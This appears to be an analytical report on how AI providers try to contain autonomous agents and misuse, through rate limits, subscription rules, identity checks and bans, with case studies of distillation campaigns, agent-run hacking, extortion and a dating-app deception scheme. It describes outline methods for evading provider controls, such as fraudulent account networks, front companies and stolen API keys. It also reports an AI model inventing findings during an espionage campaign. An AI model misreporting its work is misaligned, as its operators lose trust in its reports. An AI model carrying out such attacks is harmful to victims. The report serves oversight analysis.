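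Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten minutes, to $10 on the lowest paid tier, $50 on the next and $200 on the highest (*Rate limits*). At Fable's prices, the agent would spend about $26 every ten minutes without caching, which is over the lowest tier's limit, and about $4 with caching. A customer who has spent $100 can normally reach the second tier three days after their first payment.

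### What the limits can slow

Rate limits restrain large groups of agents better than single agents. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict how quickly traffic can grow, even when an account is below its main limit. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute would take about two and a half hours. That would give a provider some time to notice a sudden swarm of agents or a thief using a company's API key.

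Very large groups of agents also need the provider's agreement. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its "strongest lead agent", able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If each were as busy as the agent in the example, a thousand of them would cost about $600,000 a day and need more than seven times the output that Scale allows. To get higher limits, the customer would have to contact Anthropic's sales department, which could then ask what the agents are for.

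A slower agent can run for a long time without coming near any of these limits. Karpathy's *autoresearch* spends most of its time waiting for five-minute training runs. At three calls per experiment, it would make 36 calls an hour and use a tenth as many tokens as the agent in the example. With a one-hour cache, it would cost about $70 a day on Fable 5.2, or less than $25 a night. Even a Start account could run it for a week before reaching the monthly cap. These limits may therefore do little to hold back the agents that most concern people worried about AI that improves AI, since those agents may also spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

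Low limits could hold back agents more, and in the past they did. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted that OpenAI had raised GPT-5's limit in the lowest tier from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. A single request from the agent in the example would have exceeded the old limit. In 2026 Anthropic made the same increase for its Opus models, according to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents. Anthropic had just gained the use of a large SpaceX data centre. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said computing capacity had been short because the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold.

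The limits rose when capacity did, which fits the providers' usual explanation that the limits share out capacity and contain abuse. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announces lower spending requirements for reaching the higher tiers. None of the three companies says its limits are meant to prevent agents.

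High prices similarly remove the agents that are worth least to their users, which are not necessarily the most harmful. With caching, the agent in the example costs about $25 an hour, well below what an American software developer earns, so a firm that gets useful programming from it will pay. A criminal will also pay if the agent steals more than the $600 a day it costs to run. A student who wants an agent to sort email probably won't.

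### How Anthropic moved agents off subscriptions

These figures are all for the API. Anthropic and Google also sell fixed-price monthly subscriptions, which include a usage allowance for the company's own apps and coding agents. Many people found that third-party agents could use the same allowance at a fraction of the API price.

Anthropic's first major restriction on heavy use applied to its own agent, Claude Code. In July 2025 it announced that subscribers would have weekly limits from the end of August, on top of existing limits that reset every five hours. It said some people were running Claude Code continuously, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

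In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs, including OpenCode, that used subscription logins intended for Claude Code. Anthropic said these programs produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made problems hard to investigate. The following month it stated explicitly in its documentation that subscribers could use those logins only with Anthropic's products, and that developers of other products should use API keys.

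Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since the previous October, already prohibited subscribers from using bots or scripts to access its services, except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly allowed it. But people could ignore this rule fairly easily until January.

The largest dispute concerned OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It gives a model lasting memory and tools, and lets its owner instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it after Anthropic complained that the name sounded like Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running by April.

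On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in OpenClaw, and said it would soon extend the change to all third-party scaffolds. A subscriber posted the company's email on the forum Hacker News (firloop, in *Tell HN*). Anthropic wrote that these tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems and that it needed to prioritise customers using its core products. It offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on extra usage and a refund if they wanted to leave.

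Customers could still run OpenClaw on Claude. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that they had to pay through the API or buy extra usage, which Anthropic billed separately from the subscription. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed subscriptions for the way tools like OpenClaw used them.

The Next Web reports that an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of the API, while the most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. That range can describe only the heaviest users, because if all 135,000 copies of OpenClaw had used even $1,000 a day, the total would have been $135 million a day. The article also gives a price for Claude Opus 4.6 that is three times Anthropic's own, which casts some doubt on its other estimates. But even the $600-a-day agent in the example would use $200 worth of the API in eight hours, so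 the basic complaint about cost is credible.

### Google's rules for Antigravity

Google had a similar problem with Antigravity, its coding agent. *Google 強調* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, says that heavy users used their Google subscription allowances in OpenClaw and OpenCode to save on API fees, and that Google could suspend them for doing so. In February 2026, Google cut off some subscribers for using OpenClaw this way. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said that a surge in what he called malicious use had made the service worse for other customers.

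A second dispute in November began on the 28th, when a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his whole account, including his email. Many developers assumed that he had broken the rules for Antigravity, and some said they were afraid to use it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to systems that look for hijacked accounts. Noah had returned to a long-unused account and activated a free trial on it, according to *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026). Google said the suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI, and Noah agreed.

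The fear was still understandable. Under Antigravity's terms, violators could lose their "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", and some developers took this to include everything else they did with Google. On 1 December Google rewrote the clause. Sharma (2026) explains in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that developers who violate the terms can now lose access only to Antigravity, and that they can appeal. Google said this was already its normal practice, but the new wording removes a threat that probably deterred both people who would have broken the rules and people who had no intention of doing so.

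The new terms also allow other companies' scaffolds to start Antigravity and assign it tasks, even when no one is at the keyboard. Copes notes that the terms still prohibit customers from using a subscription login in another program, giving other software direct access to the model, or sharing accounts. A customer can therefore build an agent that directs Google's agent, but must pay API prices to build one directly on Google's model.

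Google permits or prohibits use based on which scaffold runs the agent, regardless of how independently the agent works. This rule may have some safety value, because a provider learns more when its own scaffold runs the job. Anthropic made a similar point when it complained about missing diagnostic data. But neither company requires customers who pay by the token to use its scaffold.

### The charge of gatekeeping

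Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features from OpenClaw into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI on 14 February, seven weeks before the change, and found the timing suspicious. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to persuade Anthropic to reconsider, but by their account they only delayed the change by a week.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* points out that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic, so other companies' continued support for the program did not show that they could afford to support it at the same scale. When asked whether OpenAI could keep its prices if it faced similar demand, Steinberger replied that the company was working on it. Anthropic's Cherny had also contributed improvements to OpenClaw that made better use of caching and so reduced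 its users' API bills, which Anthropic would hardly have wanted if it were trying to get rid of the program.

Customers made a better argument against Anthropic in the discussion of firloop's post. One commenter noted that subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, so Anthropic could control the load by lowering them. If a subscriber uses the whole allowance, the load on the servers is the same whether Claude Code or OpenClaw used it. Claude Code can also run scheduled jobs unattended. On this view, Anthropic was subsidising its own scaffold to keep customers from leaving.

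Another commenter replied that a subscription is affordable only because most people use a small part of their allowance. A person sleeps and takes weekends off, while an OpenClaw agent might use six to eight times as much. The figure was a guess, but the reasoning is sound. Lower limits would also affect people who work in short, intense bursts. Restricting which software can use a subscription is one way to separate these people from users whose agents run constantly.

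The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic was short of capacity in early 2026 and, as its email said, chose to prioritize people using its own products. A user can run an agent all night in Claude Code at the subscription price but has to pay the API price to run the same job in OpenClaw. The Next Web puts the difference at more than five times for heavy users. Competition lawyers call it a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier charges rivals so much for an input that they cannot match the price of its own finished product. Anthropic has strong competitors and may well not count as dominant, but rival scaffolds face a similar disadvantage.

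If limited computing capacity had been the only reason for the restriction, Anthropic could have let subscribers use their existing allowance in other scaffolds once it had enough. A fair test of the critics' accusation would be whether Anthropic allows this when capacity is plentiful.

### Enforcement against competitors

Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit customers from using its services to develop competing products, including by training AI models. This wording covers much more than distillation. Anthropic sells a coding agent, a general office agent and a service for hosting agents, so a customer's own agent could easily count as a competing product. Of the clauses discussed so far, this is probably the one a provider could most easily use against agent-building in general.

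The terms for API customers contain a similar clause, but Anthropic has not applied it that way. It has sold API access to the makers of many leading coding agents, including some that compete directly with Claude Code, and has boasted of doing so. The clause therefore works more as a power Anthropic can use when it chooses than as a rule it consistently enforces. Customers who build agents can't tell from the text alone whether Anthropic will object, and its position may change when it launches a product of its own.

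In 2025 Anthropic withdrew access from two companies. One was Windsurf, which made a programming editor with a built-in agent. Windsurf said in June that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct supply of several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf's users could still connect the editor to Claude with their own API keys.

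OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude. Its product still contained an agent, so Anthropic had evidently objected to OpenAI as the prospective owner. Seven months after joining Google, Mohan explained why subscribers had lost access to Antigravity.

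Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in early August 2025. It said OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test one another's models to compare performance and safety, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for comparisons and safety tests.

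Both cases are good evidence that a provider can stop a particular customer. Windsurf lost most of its supply within a week. But both companies were well known, and neither disguised itself as someone else. Anthropic also gave up some revenue in each case to avoid helping a rival.

### Were agents stopped or repriced?

Providers mostly changed the price of running third-party agents. Customers who could no longer run an agent through a subscription could still run it through the API. The main exceptions were two customers, Windsurf and OpenAI, which lost access because of who they were.

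A large enough price increase can still stop people. The Next Web reports that some OpenClaw users faced bills 10 to 50 times higher. A fiftyfold increase would turn a $20 monthly bill into $1,000, and many hobbyists would presumably give up. That partly serves the aim of stopping all agents, since there would be fewer of them. But a well-funded laboratory or a profitable fraud operation can afford the higher price, and the API doesn't restrict how independently an agent works.

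The clearest evidence that a provider was giving up revenue to prevent agent-building would be if it turned away an API customer who paid full price, only because the customer's product ran without supervision. The provider would also have to restrict its own agents, since customers might otherwise switch to them and the provider could earn more. The evidence would be stronger if the provider had spare capacity at the time and published how many such customers it had refused and what they would have paid.

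Providers accept some losses for safety. Fable 5.2 sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, which must annoy some paying scientists and security staff. But this safeguard depends on the subject of the request, whether a person or an agent sends it. OpenAI's old application review slowed the company's growth and came closer to restricting agents, but it ended before many people were building them.

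A provider that wanted fewer agents could also charge the full input price every time a scaffold resends the history. This would make the agent in the example six times as expensive, while a customer who asks single questions would pay about the same, so it would separate the two groups better than a ban could. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently lowered their prices for cached tokens. OpenAI charged $1 per million for GPT-6 Astra and charges $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic reduced its price from $0.25 for Fable 5.1 to $0.20 for Fable 5.2.

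## Whether identity checks keep barred customers out

Anthropic could cut off Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025 because both companies used Claude under their own names. A barred customer that opens accounts under other names is much harder to stop. To find such customers, OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users for passports and company records. Several Chinese AI companies that Anthropic bars have since gained substantial access to Claude anyway.

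### The banking model

When a company opens a bank account, the bank checks whether the company exists, who owns or controls it, and whether any of those people are under sanctions. It then watches for payments that don't fit the business the customer described. Banks do this because the law requires it and regulators can fine them, whereas AI providers mostly decide for themselves how much to ask.

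A provider can bar only known bad customers, or it can admit only customers it has approved. If it bars only known bad customers, one of them can get in by posing as someone else, and can try again after each refusal. If a check catches a share *q* of attempts and the attempts are independent, a customer who makes *n* attempts gets in at least once with probability 1 − *qⁿ*. Even if the check catches 95% of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. Real attempts aren't independent, because both the provider and the customer learn from the ones that are caught.

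If the provider admits only customers it has approved, applicants have to give it a reason to approve them, as developers did in OpenAI's original application review. A convincing passport alone isn't enough. Requiring approval should keep out many more barred customers, but it should also keep out nearly everyone else.

### OpenAI's organization verification

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, an identity check that gave API customers who passed access to its most advanced models. Developers needed a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not qualify. Singh (2025) reports that the stated aim was to reduce unsafe use of AI. OpenAI had recently said it would remove some accounts in China and North Korea (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*,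 2025).

Under the 90-day rule, one document could verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI has since tightened the limit. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access if they try to verify more.

OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, and a customer may need either or both, depending on the product. The identity check requires an ID and sometimes a selfie. For the business check, a firm gives its legal name and address, and OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and how the firm uses or plans to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records. It could also learn that a customer plans to build an agent, if the customer answers honestly.

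A customer who fails verification keeps any access they already had. The check therefore blocks access only to particular models and features, so a developer who can't get the newest model can still build agents with older ones.

Some developers have complained of refusals they could not understand. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a developer reports passing the ID check but still being unable to use the advanced models, and getting no explanation or second attempt. According to OpenAI's help page, nobody can manually override a result or get further details of a decision, though some customers may be able to retry or appeal. These anecdotes don't show how common such refusals are or how many were mistakes.

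### Anthropic's rules on location and ownership

Anthropic's list of countries where it offers Claude excludes China and Russia. Some Chinese companies used Claude anyway through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence agencies. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models.

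The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was thus willing to lose that revenue to exclude particular customers, but it has not given up similar revenue to exclude agents.

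The version of Anthropic's rules in force since 12 November 2026 bars any company that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or mostly owned by people or organisations there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a clarification. Several Russian outlets reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) confirms that the rules exclude these employees, but finds no difference between the May and November lists of supported countries.

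The rule's reference to control matters when ownership runs through several companies. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a customer in Germany. The Chinese firm's indirect share of the customer is only 36%, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The rule covers this case, but Anthropic can enforce it only if it finds out about the holding company.

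Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026. In June it asked individuals for a photo ID and possibly a selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. By November it was also asking organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. A registration number helps to show that a company exists, but in many countries it doesn't reveal the company's ultimate owner.

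Anthropic does not check every customer's identity. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that the company can demand identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to provide identification.

### Distillation as a test

Distilling a stronger model takes a great many of its answers, so a barred company has to gain access on a large scale and keep it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by making over 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone made over 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic didn't report how long the campaigns lasted, but it said that new accounts replaced the ones it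 banned.

In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period counted, 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
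| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February figure, though better detection may account for some of the increase. Each campaign may also have lasted longer than the period Anthropic counted. Alibaba never made more than about 3 million exchanges in a day, so its 151 million must have taken at least 50 days. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts during the campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

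At Alibaba's peak, its accounts averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, less than a tenth of the 8,640 daily requests made by the example agent in the previous section. Rate limits on individual accounts would hardly have affected a campaign like this.

The companies used Claude for more than collecting answers. Alibaba had it help with research on model design and build environments for training models, which is close to the work that worries people who fear self-improving AI. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding agents such as OpenCode, secretly passed their requests to Claude, and gave them Claude's replies. These customers thought their agents ran on DeepSeek's model. One of them was handling data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence, so a user in a second barred country was apparently reaching Claude without trying to.

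These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation when it argues for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reason to make the threat look serious. But a provider has little to gain commercially by exaggerating how badly its own controls failed. The number of exchanges is probably more reliable than the judgement of who was behind them, although Anthropic says it has high confidence in both sets of attributions.

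In these campaigns, identity checks on selected accounts did not keep determined companies out. Anthropic did not require ID from everyone, so the campaigns are weaker evidence of what universal checks would achieve.

Even an imperfect check can make evasion more expensive. If a false identity costs *c* and the account lasts *m* exchanges before the provider closes it, the check adds *c*/*m* to the cost of each exchange. The accounts in the February report averaged about 700 exchanges each. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 11,000 in ten days, if they carried all the traffic Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in that period.

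Suppose a false identity costs $50, an invented figure. Spread over an account's exchanges, that would add 7 cents to each exchange at the February average and half a cent at Zhipu's. A 1,000-token reply from Claude Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents, so an extra 7 cents would be a serious expense and an extra half a cent a minor one. A provider therefore gets much more from checking identities if it also closes bad accounts quickly, because the $50 is then spread over fewer exchanges.

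### Genuine accounts with someone else behind them

Some barred customers use accounts whose owners could pass an identity check. In one case in the September report, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. The company was a real customer, so asking for its registration number would not have stopped the criminals.

A front company challenges the ownership rule more directly. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a company that had no obvious connection to MiniMax and resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes the purpose was to collect the customers' exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought such exchanges from data vendors, so it didn't need an account for that part of its work.

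With a new approval rule, OpenAI is trying to extend identity checks to services that resell direct access to its models. According to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, approved services must keep safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations, and refuse users whom another approved service has banned. Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for other banks' customers, whom they have never met.

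Huxiu expects the rule to be particularly difficult for b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. B.ai has more than two million users and lets them pay anonymously, which makes them difficult to investigate. It must either substantially change its business or give up OpenAI's models. But the rule works only on resellers that OpenAI can find, and a front company set up to collect training data has no reason to apply for approval unless it expects to get it.

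### Release to approved customers only

Anthropic released its most advanced model of June 2026 in two forms. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went to a more limited group, according to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Customers of both had to accept 30-day data retention.

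By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the preview version that preceded it, and had found no malicious hacking that used either. All the distillation campaigns it described targeted models open to the public. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

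This is encouraging, but it only partly tests the approval process. Companies that could get millions of answers from Anthropic's public models had less reason to target Mythos. People Anthropic didn't mean to admit may also have used Mythos without any known distillation or hacking.

However, there is a good statistical reason to expect approval to work better. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,000 false alarms among a million accounts. Among 500 approved customers, it would more likely than not raise none. The provider could investigate every warning and would probably know whom to contact.

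Approved customers can still build agents, and many people may use a model through a single customer. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's employees may reach a model through the company's internal tools and agents without logging in to the provider's service. Even a provider that had vetted the company thoroughly might not know who was instructing the company's agents.

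The shutdown also showed that a provider can enforce a ban completely if it is willing to exclude everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon to approved customers, but it only released the model in late October, so there has been little time to see whether the restriction holds.

### Privacy and wrongful exclusion

Identity checks require honest customers to hand over documents that are valuable to thieves. When OpenAI launched its check, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum post, objected that the company handling the biometric data might be hacked or go bankrupt. Anthropic leaves IDs and selfies with an outside firm, Persona, and views them there when necessary, such as during an appeal. It says it does not use them to train models. This arrangement reduces the sensitive data on Anthropic's systems, but customers still have to trust Persona.

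The checks may also exclude people the rules allow. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* described Russian citizens who lost their accounts immediately after uploading their passports. One lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's policy restricts access by location and company ownership but does not mention citizenship. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints.

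EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people with Chinese passports kept their accounts after an identity check. One user passed on 31 October but lost access after a second review on 12 November.

These accounts don't prove that Anthropic was banning people for their nationality. It demands ID mainly from users it already suspects, so it may have had other evidence against them before it saw their passports. Some may have worked for Russian companies, which would make them ineligible wherever they lived. But a passport is poor evidence of where someone lives or works, and a provider that treated it as decisive would exclude many emigrants by mistake.

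OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep their existing access, which limits the harm from a mistake but also leaves a barred customer with some access. Anthropic closes the account. A company running 5,000 false accounts loses only one of them that way, but a Russian programmer in Tbilisi who has only one identity may lose months of work.

### Numbers the providers could publish

As of 12 November, Anthropic had not disclosed how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed, EconoTimes reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks mostly catch barred customers or mostly inconvenience permitted ones. The most useful figures would be how many people were checked, how many failed and why, how many appealed, and how many appeals succeeded. Providers could also report how long barred companies took to return after a ban and how much they used the model before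 being banned again.

Those figures would still leave out evaders whom nobody caught. Providers could estimate their number with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one detection system finds 4,000 fraudulent accounts, a second, independent system finds 3,000, and 2,000 accounts appear on both lists. The second system has found half of the first system's accounts, so it has probably found about half of all fraudulent accounts, which suggests a total of 6,000. Together the two systems have found 5,000, so they have missed about 1,000. If both tend to catch the same careless evaders, the true number missed will be higher.

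The price of resold access would be another useful measure. If checks kept barred customers out, those customers should have to pay more than the official price. Huxiu reports that some resellers charge only 5% to 30% of the official price. This may not mean that the checks achieve very little, because some customers aren't getting the model they pay for. In an audit that Huxiu cites, nearly 46% of tests failed to confirm that the reseller was supplying the model it advertised. Researchers could regularly buy access, test whether the model is genuine, and record the price. A lasting price rise after a provider tightened its checks would be good evidence that the checks were working.

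## Whether enforcement comes before the harm

Once a harmful customer gets past the identity checks, the provider has to notice what the customer's agents are doing and close the account. How much this protects people depends largely on how quickly the provider does it. If an agent harms *r* people a day and the provider takes *T* days to stop it, the agent harms about *rT* people in that time. Providers have published a good deal about the victims in particular cases, but much less about how long the agents had been running.

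### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money for not releasing it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for weak points, helped the criminal enter networks, chose which data to take, and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

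Anthropic did not estimate how much of this the agent did alone, though it later said that people were still directing the work. It identified the operation in June but has not said how it did so or how long the attacks had already lasted. It began developing a classifier for this type of attack only after banning the accounts, too late to protect these victims.

The next major case involved much less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding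 and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which must have slowed them down.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack went on for so long. It spent the next ten days working out the full extent, banning accounts as it found them. That is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, but in another example Claude needed only two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, which it could do at least forty times in ten days.

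The group also appears to have passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network, so the victims depended on Anthropic's warnings at least as much as on the bans.

### A breach that outsiders found

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). The attacker gave 1,088 instructions, and AI carried out 5,317 commands. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers.

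The security firm Gambit found the breach while looking for traces that hackers had left in public, one set of which included long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Claude had refused some of the requests, but apparently nobody at Anthropic stopped the attacker until an outsider got in touch.

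Some details are disputed. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to play up its discovery. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused, but Check Point Research describes the attacker using GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data throughout the campaign.

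Check Point Research also describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins. It had been running since September 2025 when researchers exposed it in April 2026, after finding a server that its operator had left open. An ordinary program carried out the break-ins. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw to maintain it and pick out the most valuable results, so the agents did less of the work than in Mexico. But the operation lasted about seven months, and it reached Claude through the standard API.

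Beginners can now run such attacks too. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies and had the agents do most of the work.

### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the distillation figures in the previous section, also describes several operations in which agents worked with little supervision:

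| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Known harm | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies | Maintained hacking tools, ran phishing campaigns and sorted stolen data | Over 300,000 identity records stolen from one of more than 20 targets | Not stated |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company | About three weeks on one stolen API key |
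| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched for software flaws and collected documents while their owners were away | About 50 targets, with data taken from at least two | Not stated |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them | API keys stolen from an AI vendor, then attacks on about 30 AI companies | About four days for the 30 attacks |
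| A French-speaking activist | Scouted targets and reviewed code | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | One month |
| A Chinese app studio | Posed as people on dating apps | At least 25,000 people deceived | Two weeks counted |

Anthropic gives no percentages for the agents' share of the work. In the hacking cases, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. An agent's independence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do, so providers have reason to look at what agents do, not only how long they run unattended.

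The attacks were often very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an alert had gone to a human reviewer overnight, the attacker would probably have finished before the reviewer arrived at work.

The dating scheme was slower but reached far more people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each known victim. Three in four profiles in the apps' feeds were AI characters, and users paid to keep talking to them. Anthropic could not tell from any single exchange that anyone was being deceived, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. The scheme reached almost 1,800 people a day on average, so even a few days' delay mattered.

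Anthropic did stop some projects early. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. Anthropic also counts its ban on a French advertising agency as an early success. The agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which had already published at least 8,913 articles, but few real people had responded to them.

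That second case is weaker evidence for early enforcement than it seems, because the articles might have gone unread even without a ban. Propaganda needs an audience, which takes time to build, and Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to find one.

Anthropic explains how it began investigating each of the nine influence operations. It found seven through its own work and the other two through tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. For the break-ins, it doesn't say what first drew its attention or how much time passed before the bans, so nobody outside the company can calculate *T*.

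### OpenAI's talking rifle and a returning network

In early 2025, an engineer known online as STS 3D connected a motorised rifle to OpenAI's voice service. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the device went viral after a video on Reddit showed him giving it spoken orders. The model interpreted them, and the rifle aimed and fired at nearby walls, apparently with blanks. A person gave every order, so the system had little independence.

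Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that OpenAI ended the engineer's access for breaking its rules on weapons and on automating systems that affect people's safety. OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation before Futurism asked about it. It did not say when it first noticed the project, and it could have learned of it from the video the engineer had published himself. Few criminals would publish such evidence. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but the engineer had already built and fired the weapon before he lost access.

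OpenAI's other published cases mostly concern scams, hacking and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, about two a month. According to the report, offenders were mainly using AI to speed up existing methods. One network, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be other companies' video models.

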